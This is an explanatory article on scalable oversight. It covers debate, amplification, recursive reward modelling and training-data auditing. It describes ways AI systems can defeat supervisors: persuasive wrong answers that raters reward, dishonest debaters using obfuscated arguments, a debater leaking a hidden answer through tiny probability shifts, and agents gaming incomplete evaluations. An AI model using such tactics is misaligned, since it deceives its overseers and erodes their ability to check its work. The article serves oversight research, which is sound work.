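# Scalable Oversight Methods and the Place of Training-Data Auditing Among Them

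## The problem of supervising a system that outperforms its supervisor

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system well enough to train or trust it when the system is better than its supervisor at the task. It is a research area within AI safety that arises from how developers make large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. At several points in that process, a person has to judge whether a document, an answer or a piece of code is good. The judgement is useful as long as the person can tell good work from bad. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to keep it useful when the person no longer can.

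Most of the proposed methods help people judge what a model has written or done. Another proposal is to audit the data the model learns from, because people can read documents but not the numbers inside a neural network. It is an open question how much such an audit can catch that the other methods miss, and vice versa.

### Where human judgement enters training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a corpus of web pages, books and code that can run to trillions of words. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Nobody grades these predictions, because the text already contains the answer. People exercise judgement earlier and less directly, when they choose the sources and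 write the filters that remove unwanted documents, and they read only a small fraction of what remains.

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. The simplest form of post-training is training on examples. People write requests and good responses to them, and the model learns to predict the responses just as it learned to predict the pretraining corpus. These datasets are tiny compared with the corpus, and when people write them, they use their judgement on every line. Developers also have other models write examples, and people may then check only a sample.

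For many tasks, it is easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. In training on human preferences, the language model produces two responses to the same request and a rater marks the better one. These marked pairs are the preference data. Engineers then usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. The reward model applies an estimate of the raters' judgement to far more responses than the raters saw.

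That last step is a case of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a reward for the attempt, and is trained to make highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. The reward can come from a model that imitates human raters, but in mathematics and programming, a program can often compute it by comparing a final answer with a known one or by running tests on the code. People then make their judgments in advance, when they choose the tasks and write the tests, and if the tests miss an error, training can reward answers that contain it.

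### When a good answer and a plausible one look alike

We can calculate what happens to preference training when raters fall behind from the Bradley–Terry model, the formula on which reward models are commonly based. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). A reward model trained on raters who prefer A with probability *p* will therefore learn a score gap of *d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

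Suppose A is correct and B is wrong but fluent. If raters choose A 90% of the time, the gap is about 2.2 in favour of the correct answer, and occasional mistakes do little harm. If they choose A half the time, the gap is zero, and training favours neither answer. If B is persuasive enough that they choose A only 40% of the time, the gap is about −0.4, and training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Hiring more raters does not help, because averaging removes random mistakes but not the ones raters share.

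The problem also tends to get worse as training goes on. When raters cannot check the substance of a response, they reward features such as confidence or a tidy layout. The model then produces more of these features, and raters do no better than chance on more of the pairs they compare.

Long code changes are an example of work that a reviewer cannot really check. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own models, reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. The engineer could see that the errors had fallen, but it is harder to establish that each change was sound. Reading all 800 at half an hour each would take ten working weeks. The error count would fall whether a change removed a fault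 or merely stopped the system from reporting it, so the count alone could not rule out hidden faults, though Anthropic reports none.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was running 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. The figure is self-reported, and it measures how much work agents did, not how much of it people checked or needed to check.

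Evidence on whether human reviewers can keep up with AI-assisted coding is mixed. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined public AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the others. They interpret this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention, which is plausible, though comment counts are only a proxy for attention. Commercial firms seem to have responded differently. In a study summarised in TechRadar's *Les agents IA écrivent beaucoup plus de code*, Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that firms' code output rose by about 30% with AI. Reviewers there kept up, making 35% more comments, but the average review lengthened from about 7 days to 10.5.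 Bodkin and colleagues think that sheer volume may overwhelm human oversight long before models write anything that an expert could not understand.

### Origin and definition of the term

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" and named it as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The problem was originally a shortage of time. In the paper's example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot want to maximise something like how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained on that check can do well by covering the mess.

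Amodei and colleagues discuss semi-supervised reinforcement learning at more length than any other remedy. The agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts, perhaps 10%, and has to learn which easily observed signals predict the reward and under what conditions. This approach assumes that a person can recognize good work by examining it closely, but can examine only a small share of it that way.

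Bowman, Hyun and colleagues gave the definition that most later work cites in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most ...". Giving the supervisor more time may not help, because the model has knowledge or skill that the supervisor lacks. Bowman and colleagues also include models that deliberately mislead their supervisors, and they expect any solution to involve getting trustworthy information out of untrustworthy models. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the problem both to the cost of frequent human evaluation and to behaviour too complex to evaluate.

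Some writers now use "scalable oversight" more narrowly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) defines it as the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, and LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight*, a wiki entry on a forum for AI safety research, describes it as an approach in which AIs supervise each other. Both definitions refer to a family of techniques, while the 2022 definition refers to a problem. The 2022 definition does not specify what the overseer examines, or whether the overseer whose judgement the method extends is a person or a weaker model. An audit of training data can count as scalable oversight only under this broader definition.

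### What an overseer can inspect, and when

| Object of inspection | What the overseer does | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output | Rates an answer, reviews a code change, watches an agent's actions | During training, to supply the reward; after it, in tests and in use |
| An argument about the output | Weighs what a critic, or two opposed models, say for and against an answer | During training and after it |
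| The reasoning steps | Checks the model's written working line by line | During training and after it |
| The model's internals | Measures weights and the activity they produce | On any saved version of the model, during training or after it |
| The training data | Reads, samples or measures documents, examples and preference pairs | Before training; again afterwards, to look for the cause of a behaviour |

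The best-known methods work on the upper rows. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In amplification, copies of a model answer the easier parts of a hard question. Supervising reasoning steps has had some success in mathematics, where it can outperform supervising final answers alone (Overman and Bayati, 2026, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*), but it depends on the written steps being the ones that led to the answer. Inspecting a model's internals avoids that dependence, but nobody can yet predict in general how a large model will behave from its weights.

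Training data is the only object in the table that exists before the model, at least for pretraining and training by examples. A developer who finds a bad document before training can delete it, but fixing a flaw the model has already learned may require retraining. Reinforcement learning is an exception because the model generates much of its own data during training. An auditor can examine the tasks and scoring rules beforehand, but not the attempts that will earn reward.

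Training-data auditing has so far been somewhat separate from the rest of the field. Bowman and colleagues list plain conversation with the model, debate, a single-debater variant of debate, and a family of methods built on critique and decomposition. Overman and Bayati add, among others, training on a weaker supervisor's labels and model feedback based on written principles. Neither list includes reading the model's training data.

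### Two meanings of "data auditing"

The phrase "data auditing" has two common uses. In oversight, it means examining a dataset to judge what a model trained on it will be like. In privacy and copyright disputes, it means testing a finished model to determine whether the developer trained it on a particular text, such as a novelist's book or a hospital's patient records.

Researchers often call the second kind of test membership inference. A model tends to predict text from its training data more easily than comparable text that is new to it, so the auditor compares the model's predictions on the suspect passage with its predictions on similar passages that it cannot have seen. A positive result is evidence that the novel was in the corpus. It does not show whether the novel made the model more or less honest, which is the kind of question a dataset audit is meant to answer.

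### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence about these checks comes from theory, controlled experiments and observation of real training runs. A proof shows that a method works under certain conditions, such as both sides in a debate arguing as well as possible. The result applies even to models that nobody has built yet, if they meet the conditions. But a proof cannot establish whether actual models and judges meet them.

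*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that scalable oversight methods are hard to test, because they are meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and so people will also struggle to verify that a method has worked. Sandwiching, an experimental design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result only at the end.

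Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which answer keys replaced experts. Participants answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story with five minutes to find the answer, while chatting with an assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The test was small, with 100 questions per task and results from four people on each. The researchers excluded a fifth person on each task who had done so well unaided that the premise of the design no longer held. No one had trained the assistant to deceive, so the result bears more on supervising an unreliable model than a hostile one.

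Experiments establish cause and effect in the setting the researchers built, and the results may not hold in other settings. Anthropic reports that its agents found a method for training a strong model under a weak supervisor, and that the method did very well in the experiment but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Observation of real training runs has the opposite strengths. Developers' records can show that a problem occurred in a full-sized, deployed model, or that a particular kind of document got into the data. They seldom isolate the cause, since developers change many things between model versions and companies choose what to publish. There is little evidence of this kind about the oversight methods themselves. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The nearest thing may be the automated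 reviewer that now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they take effect. The company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site, but the reviewer only checks code, so this result doesn't show how well such a critic would supervise a model's training.

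## What the theory of debate guarantees

When raters cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one, their ratings can train a model to persuade. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second model that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes. A person who could not answer the question alone then only has to judge the argument between the two models.

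### The game

A debate has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

The judge might be told to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debaters may give the same answer, though experimenters usually assign them opposing ones. The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent collusion. If both debaters could earn a bonus for seeming honest, they could get it by agreeing on a lie. After training, a developer can use the model's answer without running the debate.

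Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, only a single path through all the possible arguments. If both sides choose their best points, the end of that path indicates which answer was better. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this the central claim of their proposal and say that only experiments can show where it holds.

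### A ledger of 1,024 entries

Suppose a company's ledger has 1,024 entries that add up to $512,000, and Alice claims they add up to $512,900. The judge has time for a little arithmetic and can look up one entry.

Alice has to state a total for each half of the ledger. She gives $256,400 for the first 512 entries and $256,500 for the rest, and the judge confirms that the two figures add up to her claim. Since the claim is false, at least one of the figures must be false. Bob has added up both halves and knows that the second comes to $255,600, so he disputes the second figure. Alice then splits the disputed 512 entries into two groups of 256 and gives a total for each, and Bob again picks a false one. After ten rounds, only entry 707 is left, and Alice is committed to the claim that it is $1,400. The judge looks it up, finds $500, and declares Bob the winner.

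If Alice had told the truth, all her subtotals would have been correct. Whichever one Bob disputed, the trail would have ended at an entry that matched her figure. The honest side wins either way, and the judge does ten additions and one lookup instead of 1,023 additions. The judge avoids even more work with a larger ledger, since a million entries take only 20 rounds and a billion take 30.

The method relies on Bob knowing which half is wrong. If he had to guess each time, and only one entry were false, his chance of reaching it would be 1 in 1,024.

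### Questions in PSPACE

Irving and colleagues use the same halving trick to count prime numbers, and they present it as a case of a general theorem. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally in a debate of polynomial length. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough definition of feasible work. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes questions that seem to need exponential time, such as which player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves.

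The judge can settle harder questions as the models are allowed more statements. A polynomial-time judge alone can settle only questions in the class P. If one model may propose a solution for the judge to check, the judge can settle questions in NP, such as whether a school can timetable its classes without clashes. If a second model may reply, the judge can settle whether some proposal survives every possible reply. With a polynomial number of statements, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than P, although nobody has proved it.

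The limit is on memory and not on time because the debaters can repeatedly halve the stretch of computation in dispute. In each round, Alice states what the computer's memory would contain at the midpoint of that stretch, and Bob says which half is wrong. A computation of 2^100 steps is far too long for any computer to run, but 100 halvings reduce the dispute to one step, which the judge checks. Memory is limited because its contents have to be short enough to write down and read.

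*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of such a debate the judge has to read. In one of its protocols, Alice writes down every intermediate value of a computation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed value and the two values it should follow from. This takes log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a computation with *s* elementary steps, or 23 bits for about a million steps. The paper proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. No protocol can do much better, because the judge needs at least log₂ *n* bits for any question whose answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. These results count only the bits the judge reads, and a person may need a long time to understand a short passage.

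These theorems assume that both debaters play optimally. At every turn, each must find the statement that does best against the best possible replies, however much computation that takes. In the example with 2^100 steps, both would have to know what the memory contains halfway through a computation that nobody can run. The judge must also make no errors in applying the rule that decides the winner.

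Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and acknowledge that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that nearly optimal debaters will also be honest, sometimes missing an argument but not trying to mislead, though they describe this hope as far from a solid argument. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Using the same network for both sides makes them equally strong, apart from any advantage in speaking first or last.

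### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, and in 2020 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit that limit. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number *x* that is the product of two very large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that *x* is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time.

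Alice claims that *x* is prime. To support the claim, she divides the numbers below *x* into ranges and states that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test and knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he cannot tell which. He picks a range, Alice divides it into smaller ones, and he has to guess again. He will almost certainly end up disputing a true statement, and the judge will rule against him. Alice can win this way even though she doesn't know where the factors are either.

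This debate has the same structure as the dispute over the ledger, but Bob could add up half a ledger and cannot search half of an enormous range of numbers. The PSPACE theorem still holds, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the factors, so it doesn't apply to debaters who can't.

A judge who understood the Miller–Rabin test could run it and ignore the debate. The more worrying cases are those where a debater has good reason to think an argument is wrong, but the judge cannot check that reason. The judge sees Bob fail to find a flaw and cannot tell whether the argument is sound or the flaw is too well hidden. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, which suggests that training could produce them without anyone designing them.

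### Arguments that a person could check in full

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by having Alice write out her whole argument in small steps. Bob then points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side's work grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The method is called doubly efficient because the debaters' work stays polynomial and the judge's is much smaller.

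Under this protocol, Alice cannot hide a flaw in her argument, because each step is easy to check on its own and Bob has time to check them all. To defend her claim about *x*, she would have to write out a search through all the possible factors, which would be longer than the rules allow.

The guarantee therefore covers only conclusions that have an argument of manageable length whose every step a careful person could verify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a contract. If the model could justify each sentence in terms a person could check, a rater would need to see only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract. They acknowledge that very capable systems may reach correct conclusions for which no such argument exists.

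Their analysis also explains why the method needs two debaters. A classic theorem shows that a weak checker can verify one powerful prover's claims about any problem in PSPACE. The theorem does not hold when the computation has to consult a black box, such as human judgement, that gives answers but cannot be analysed from outside. Competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible again.

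Human judgement is also noisy, and the original proposal had no good way to handle this. In a long simulation with random steps, a dishonest debater could choose the outcome of each step so that each looked plausible but the final result was very unlikely. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice states a probability for each step, and the two debaters jointly generate the random number that decides the outcome, so neither can choose it.

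Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice is reviewing the research. She leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and Bob wins otherwise.

The theorem for noisy judgement also requires that, if the probabilities of the human answers shift by a small amount, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements needed then grows with *K*² and does not depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be large. When *K* = 1, the protocol as printed requires the judge to detect errors of 1 in 600 in Alice's stated probability, and the formula for the sample size gives about 20 million judgements for one disputed step. Constants in such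 proofs are often loose, and a machine-checked version of the theorem uses different ones.

The poll in the caffeine example measures what people think of the study, and the theorem treats that as the correct answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that formal analyses of debate generally make this assumption. It studies a person who questions a single model and sometimes makes mistakes in checking its replies. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail, so a protocol with more rounds can be safer in theory but less reliable when the judge is tired. The ledger debate, for example, needs eleven checks. A judge who gets each one right 99% of the time will get all of them right about 90% of the time. At 95% per check, the figure falls to 57%.

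### Putting probabilities on the parts of an argument

Debate was attractive because it could go straight to the disputed point, and writing out every step gives up much of that advantage. The 2025 work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues restores it and gives the debaters new roles. Alice, now the prover, breaks the claim into parts. Bob, now the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true and doesn't need to find the faulty one.

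Alice first gives an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that it is correct. Alice then says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides her answer into a few subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, and the protocol compares them with his estimate for the whole. If they are inconsistent, Alice gains in proportion to the inconsistency if she named the direction of Bob's error correctly, and loses if she named the wrong direction. She then picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and the next round starts from there. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates for the subclaims. The stakes rise with each round, so if Bob bluffs early, he loses more when the bluff fails.

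Alice gains very little from an obfuscated argument in this game. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to pick one, and it will probably be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same thing in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Bob lost the older game when nobody could find the flaw, but Alice loses this one because she has to identify an error in Bob's probabilities.

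However, Bob can also put low probabilities on the parts of a sound argument. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each part has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability *ρε* of being wrong. A low *ρ* means the conclusion can still be right if some parts are wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a certain drug effective. Suppose 400 of 600 studies do. The claim fails only if about 100 of those 400 turn out to be worthless. If those 100 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being among them, and the claim is certain to fail, so *ρ* is 4. A mathematical proof with 400 indispensable steps is far more fragile. One error at a random step ruins it, although each step has only a 1 in 400 chance of containing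 that error, so *ρ* is 400.

The ledger is fragile in the same way. A total is correct only if both half-totals are, so *ρ* is 2 at each of the ten levels. The theorem's guaranteed reward for an honest prover shrinks by a factor of *ρ* per level, to about 1/2,000 here. Training would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal, no fewer than the older game needs when Bob guesses at random. Prover-estimator debate thus suits conclusions that rest on many partly independent pieces of evidence. For exact reasoning, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs that a computer can check.

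Under the main theorem, an honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it comes out ahead against any estimator. Without stability, the protocol may reject true claims. Against a dishonest prover, there is always an estimator who keeps the average reward for wrong answers low, whether or not the argument is stable. The estimator's work is comparable to the prover's as long as each round has few subclaims. One factor in the bound on that work multiplies by eight with each added subclaim, from 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten. A claim that rests on hundreds of studies would therefore have to be broken into small groups of subclaims over several layers, with every layer stable.

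An error in how an earlier preprint defined stability affected this theorem, and the July 2026 revision corrects both the definition and the proof. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge can still reach a wrong verdict on any one of them. The proof constructs the estimator by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires true answers that take exponential computing power to obtain. It shows that a good and fairly efficient estimator exists, but does not show whether training would find one.

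### Whether debaters can learn the judge

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the theory has concentrated on the wrong difficulty. The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters know exactly how the judge will rule. In training, they have to learn this from the verdicts, so a winning strategy may exist that no learner can discover.

They also doubt that worst-case complexity captures what makes an AI system more capable than a person. No computer is likely to solve the hardest instances of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones. When a program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such instances, it has probably learned regularities in the ones that occur in nature. On this view, an overseer is at a disadvantage mostly because of what the system has learned, and a theory of oversight should address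 what debaters can learn from a judge and how quickly.

In Lechner and colleagues' model, questions arrive one at a time. The proposer gives an answer, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge delivers a verdict. The debaters know a set of rules the judge might be using, but not which one, and they never see the true answers. The model measures success by how many wrong answers the proposer gives over time. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A plausible reason is that cooperating debaters can choose arguments to find out how the judge decides, whereas opposed debaters choose them to win.

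This is a weak argument for replacing opponents with partners. Cooperation works in the model because both debaters aim at the correct answer, and oversight is meant to secure that aim. But the finding does show that a good strategy for debating before a known judge may be a poor one for learning about an unknown judge.

Lechner and colleagues' results on judging errors have more direct practical consequences. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a good algorithm can bring its error rate down to about the share of labels that are wrong. They prove that debate can be much more sensitive to wrong verdicts. For any constant *d* greater than 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* times *k* when the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. A small share of wrong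 verdicts can therefore produce a much larger share of wrong answers, however long training continues.

These are constructed problems, and the proofs do not establish how common they are in practice. Language models also start with an advantage that the formal model captures only when the set of possible judges is small. The 2023 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumes that pretraining has already taught the debaters a great deal about how people judge. If that is right, they have much less to learn from the verdicts. But Irving and colleagues pointed to a danger in training that theorems about optimal play do not address. Two debaters who have become honest might forget how to expose lies, and one could then start lying again and win for a while.

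### Misleading a judge with true statements

Even a debate that ends in the correct verdict may leave the judge with a distorted picture. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win in several ways, so it can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. A model with another aim can use this freedom to pursue that aim without weakening its case. In the review of caffeine research, for instance, a debater could reach the right conclusion while quoting mostly studies that reflect well on one manufacturer.

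Holland and colleagues prove a narrower version of this claim for doubly-efficient debate. The judge in that protocol has to accept small errors in Alice's stated probabilities, because a poll cannot measure opinion exactly. Alice can therefore move each probability slightly up or down, depending on the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question that the debate is not about. Each shift is too small to lose her the debate and carries little information, but that information can add up in proportion to the number of rounds, until the transcript reveals the hidden answer.

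The theorem measures how much information about the hidden question reaches the judge, not how far a person's beliefs would move. It supports the general worry about framing but does not show how serious the effect would be for human judges. Irving and colleagues had suggested telling judges to penalise misleading behaviour when the other debater reveals it. That could work against a slanted choice of studies, which an opponent can describe, but it is less promising against hundreds of tiny shifts, each within the permitted error.

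As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the second debater look for persistent bias across a sliding window of rounds, which makes shifts that are individually harmless visible as a pattern. The check requires more work from the judge and limits this strategy, but it does not guarantee that the transcript contains no other hidden information.

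## What the theory of amplification assumes

In amplification, a person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone, splits it into easier ones, and has copies of a model answer those. Unlike in debate, no opposing model looks for mistakes in the answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method. Each round of training is supposed to produce a better model, which lets the person answer harder questions in the next round.

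### The training loop

The loop starts with a person, *H*, and a model, *X*, which at first answers at random.

1. *H* receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of *X* answers the smaller question. *H* asks a few more in the same way and then composes an answer to the original question.
3. Training adjusts *X* to give that final answer directly when it receives the original question.
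4. The loop returns to step 1 with the new *X*.

In the early rounds, the copies don't help, so *X* can only learn answers that *H* can give unaided. *H* can then use those answers to answer slightly harder questions, which *X* learns to answer in turn. If Amplify(*X*) stands for *H* and the copies working together, one round is *X*ₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(*X*ₙ)). To reduce the human time needed, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how *H* asks questions and combines answers, and this model generates the examples *X* learns from.

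Amplification improves the answers, because a coordinated team can do better than one copy, but it is slow. If *H* asks five questions and each copy asks five more, a tree six levels deep has more than 15,000 questions at the bottom. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the team and answer at once, so the next round needs only one more level of splitting. The new model is usually a little less accurate than the team.

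*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary that gave the loop its common name, compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero searches through continuations to find a better move than its network's first choice, then trains the network to choose that move. The rules of Go determine who has won, so bad moves eventually show up as lost games. Amplification has no such outside standard, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how *H* splits questions and combines the results.

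According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), with unlimited data and computing power and perfect imitation, the loop would produce a model that answers as an enormous tree of people would if they could all consult one another. The hope is that such a tree is safe because it consists only of people, whose instructions the designers control.

### The error arithmetic

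Suppose *H* has to total the ledger of 1,024 entries from the debate example, but can only look up one entry or add two numbers. In the first round, *X* learns to report single entries. In the second, *H* asks two copies of *X* for one entry each and adds the results, and *X* learns to total pairs. The number of entries *X* can total doubles with each round, so after eleven rounds *X* can total the whole ledger, although *H* has never done more than one addition per question.

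The final answer depends on a tree with 1,024 lookups at its leaves and 1,023 additions above them. If each lookup has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.999^1024, or about 36%. If distillation also makes one answer in a thousand wrong at each point above the leaves, the chance that every answer in the tree is right falls to about 13%. A 99% chance of getting every lookup right would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect in tests on toy problems. At each depth, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down, because it needed several correct answers at once.

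Error checking can greatly change these figures. If three copies do each lookup and the majority decides, a result is wrong only when at least two of them err, and the chance that all 1,024 results are right rises to 99.7%. This assumes the copies err independently, but copies of one model often make the same mistakes. If all three share one in ten of their errors, the chance drops to about 90%.

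A second check is to total the odd-numbered and even-numbered entries separately, with fresh lookups, and compare their sum with the first total. A mismatch shows that there is an error but not where it is. In the toy problems, a program stood in for *H* and returned a question mark when the copies' answers were inconsistent. This turns some wrong answers into missing ones, which do less harm.

A check at each level can keep the error rate from growing with the size of the tree. In the ledger, each total depends on two smaller ones, so the error rate roughly doubles at every level without a check. Repairing more than half of the errors at each level would stop the growth. If every answer depended on ten others, the check would have to repair more than nine in ten. The ledger is also unusually fragile, and a conclusion with more independent support can still be right when a few leaves are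 wrong.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a related method in which the helpers assist in evaluating the answer but do not produce it. A person first trains an agent, *A*₁, on tasks that people can judge unaided, using a reward model learned from human feedback. *A*₁ then helps the person judge the work of a more capable agent, *A*₂, and *A*₂ helps the person judge the work of *A*₃.

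Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every training attempt would take a person far too long, so in recursive reward modelling, helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The person uses their reports to score the book. The helpers write none of the book, and the agent can try anything that might earn a high score. Under amplification, copies of the model might instead draft scenes for the person to combine, and the new model would learn to imitate the result.

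That freedom is the method's main advantage and its main risk. An imitator is trained to reproduce what the tree of people would have written, while an agent that pursues a reward can find ideas that nobody in the tree would have had. Hubinger points out that this also makes the end result harder to analyse, because the corresponding tree contains models as well as people, and reward training may have given those models goals of their own.

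The method assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding it, but argue that it holds again if the agent must also explain its answer. For example, checking the ledger's total takes as much work as computing it, but if the agent must also give its subtotals, a helper can dispute one of them. Recursive reward modelling then looks much like debate.

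The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks the novel for plagiarism, the agent can earn a high score by copying a good book. A missed question is more dangerous here than in amplification, because reward training pushes the agent towards whatever the evaluation doesn't cover. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list aspects to evaluate and another point out what is missing. They leave open whether a helper's mistakes would grow from one agent to the next, and suggest using several helpers or training some to find errors.

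### Whether hard tasks can be split

Both methods work only if hard tasks can be split into pieces that a person can judge. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two designs for a public transit system. *H* might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Helpers can split the question of usefulness into questions about the needs of particular groups of passengers and the capacity of the busiest routes. *H* then weighs the answers, which requires value judgements as well as facts. *X* is supposed to learn those judgements too.

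Proponents of amplification mainly defend this assumption by arguing that splitting a task among copies of a model only has to help a little. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, their answers can still be used to improve the next model. The copies can work one after another, so tasks that are hard to do in parallel are no obstacle. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though they have to deal with such tasks, as well as career concerns and office politics that the copies don't have.

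This defence is weaker than it seems, because small gains add up only if distillation preserves them. Suppose each round of amplification raises a model's ability by 10% and distillation then lowers it by 5%. Ability doubles in about 16 rounds. If distillation instead lowers it by 10%, ability falls by 1% per round.

Some thinking may be impossible to break into smaller tasks. Hubinger asks whether a tree of people could reproduce a flash of insight. If it couldn't, and the most valuable tasks depended on such insights, amplified models would lose out to models trained less carefully. Leike and colleagues raise a similar doubt about imitation. An expert may solve a problem by analogy with another field, and little of that reasoning shows in the expert's actions.

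Critics have made the same point by imagining helpers who each work for one day and start out knowing only arithmetic. For these helpers to invent a new method in calculus, either one of them would have to learn calculus in a day, or they would have to follow rules they did not understand. Christiano has replied that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and that experiments on simple, concrete tasks should settle the disagreement. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the 2018 experiments could not settle it, because a hand-written program did all the splitting of tasks.

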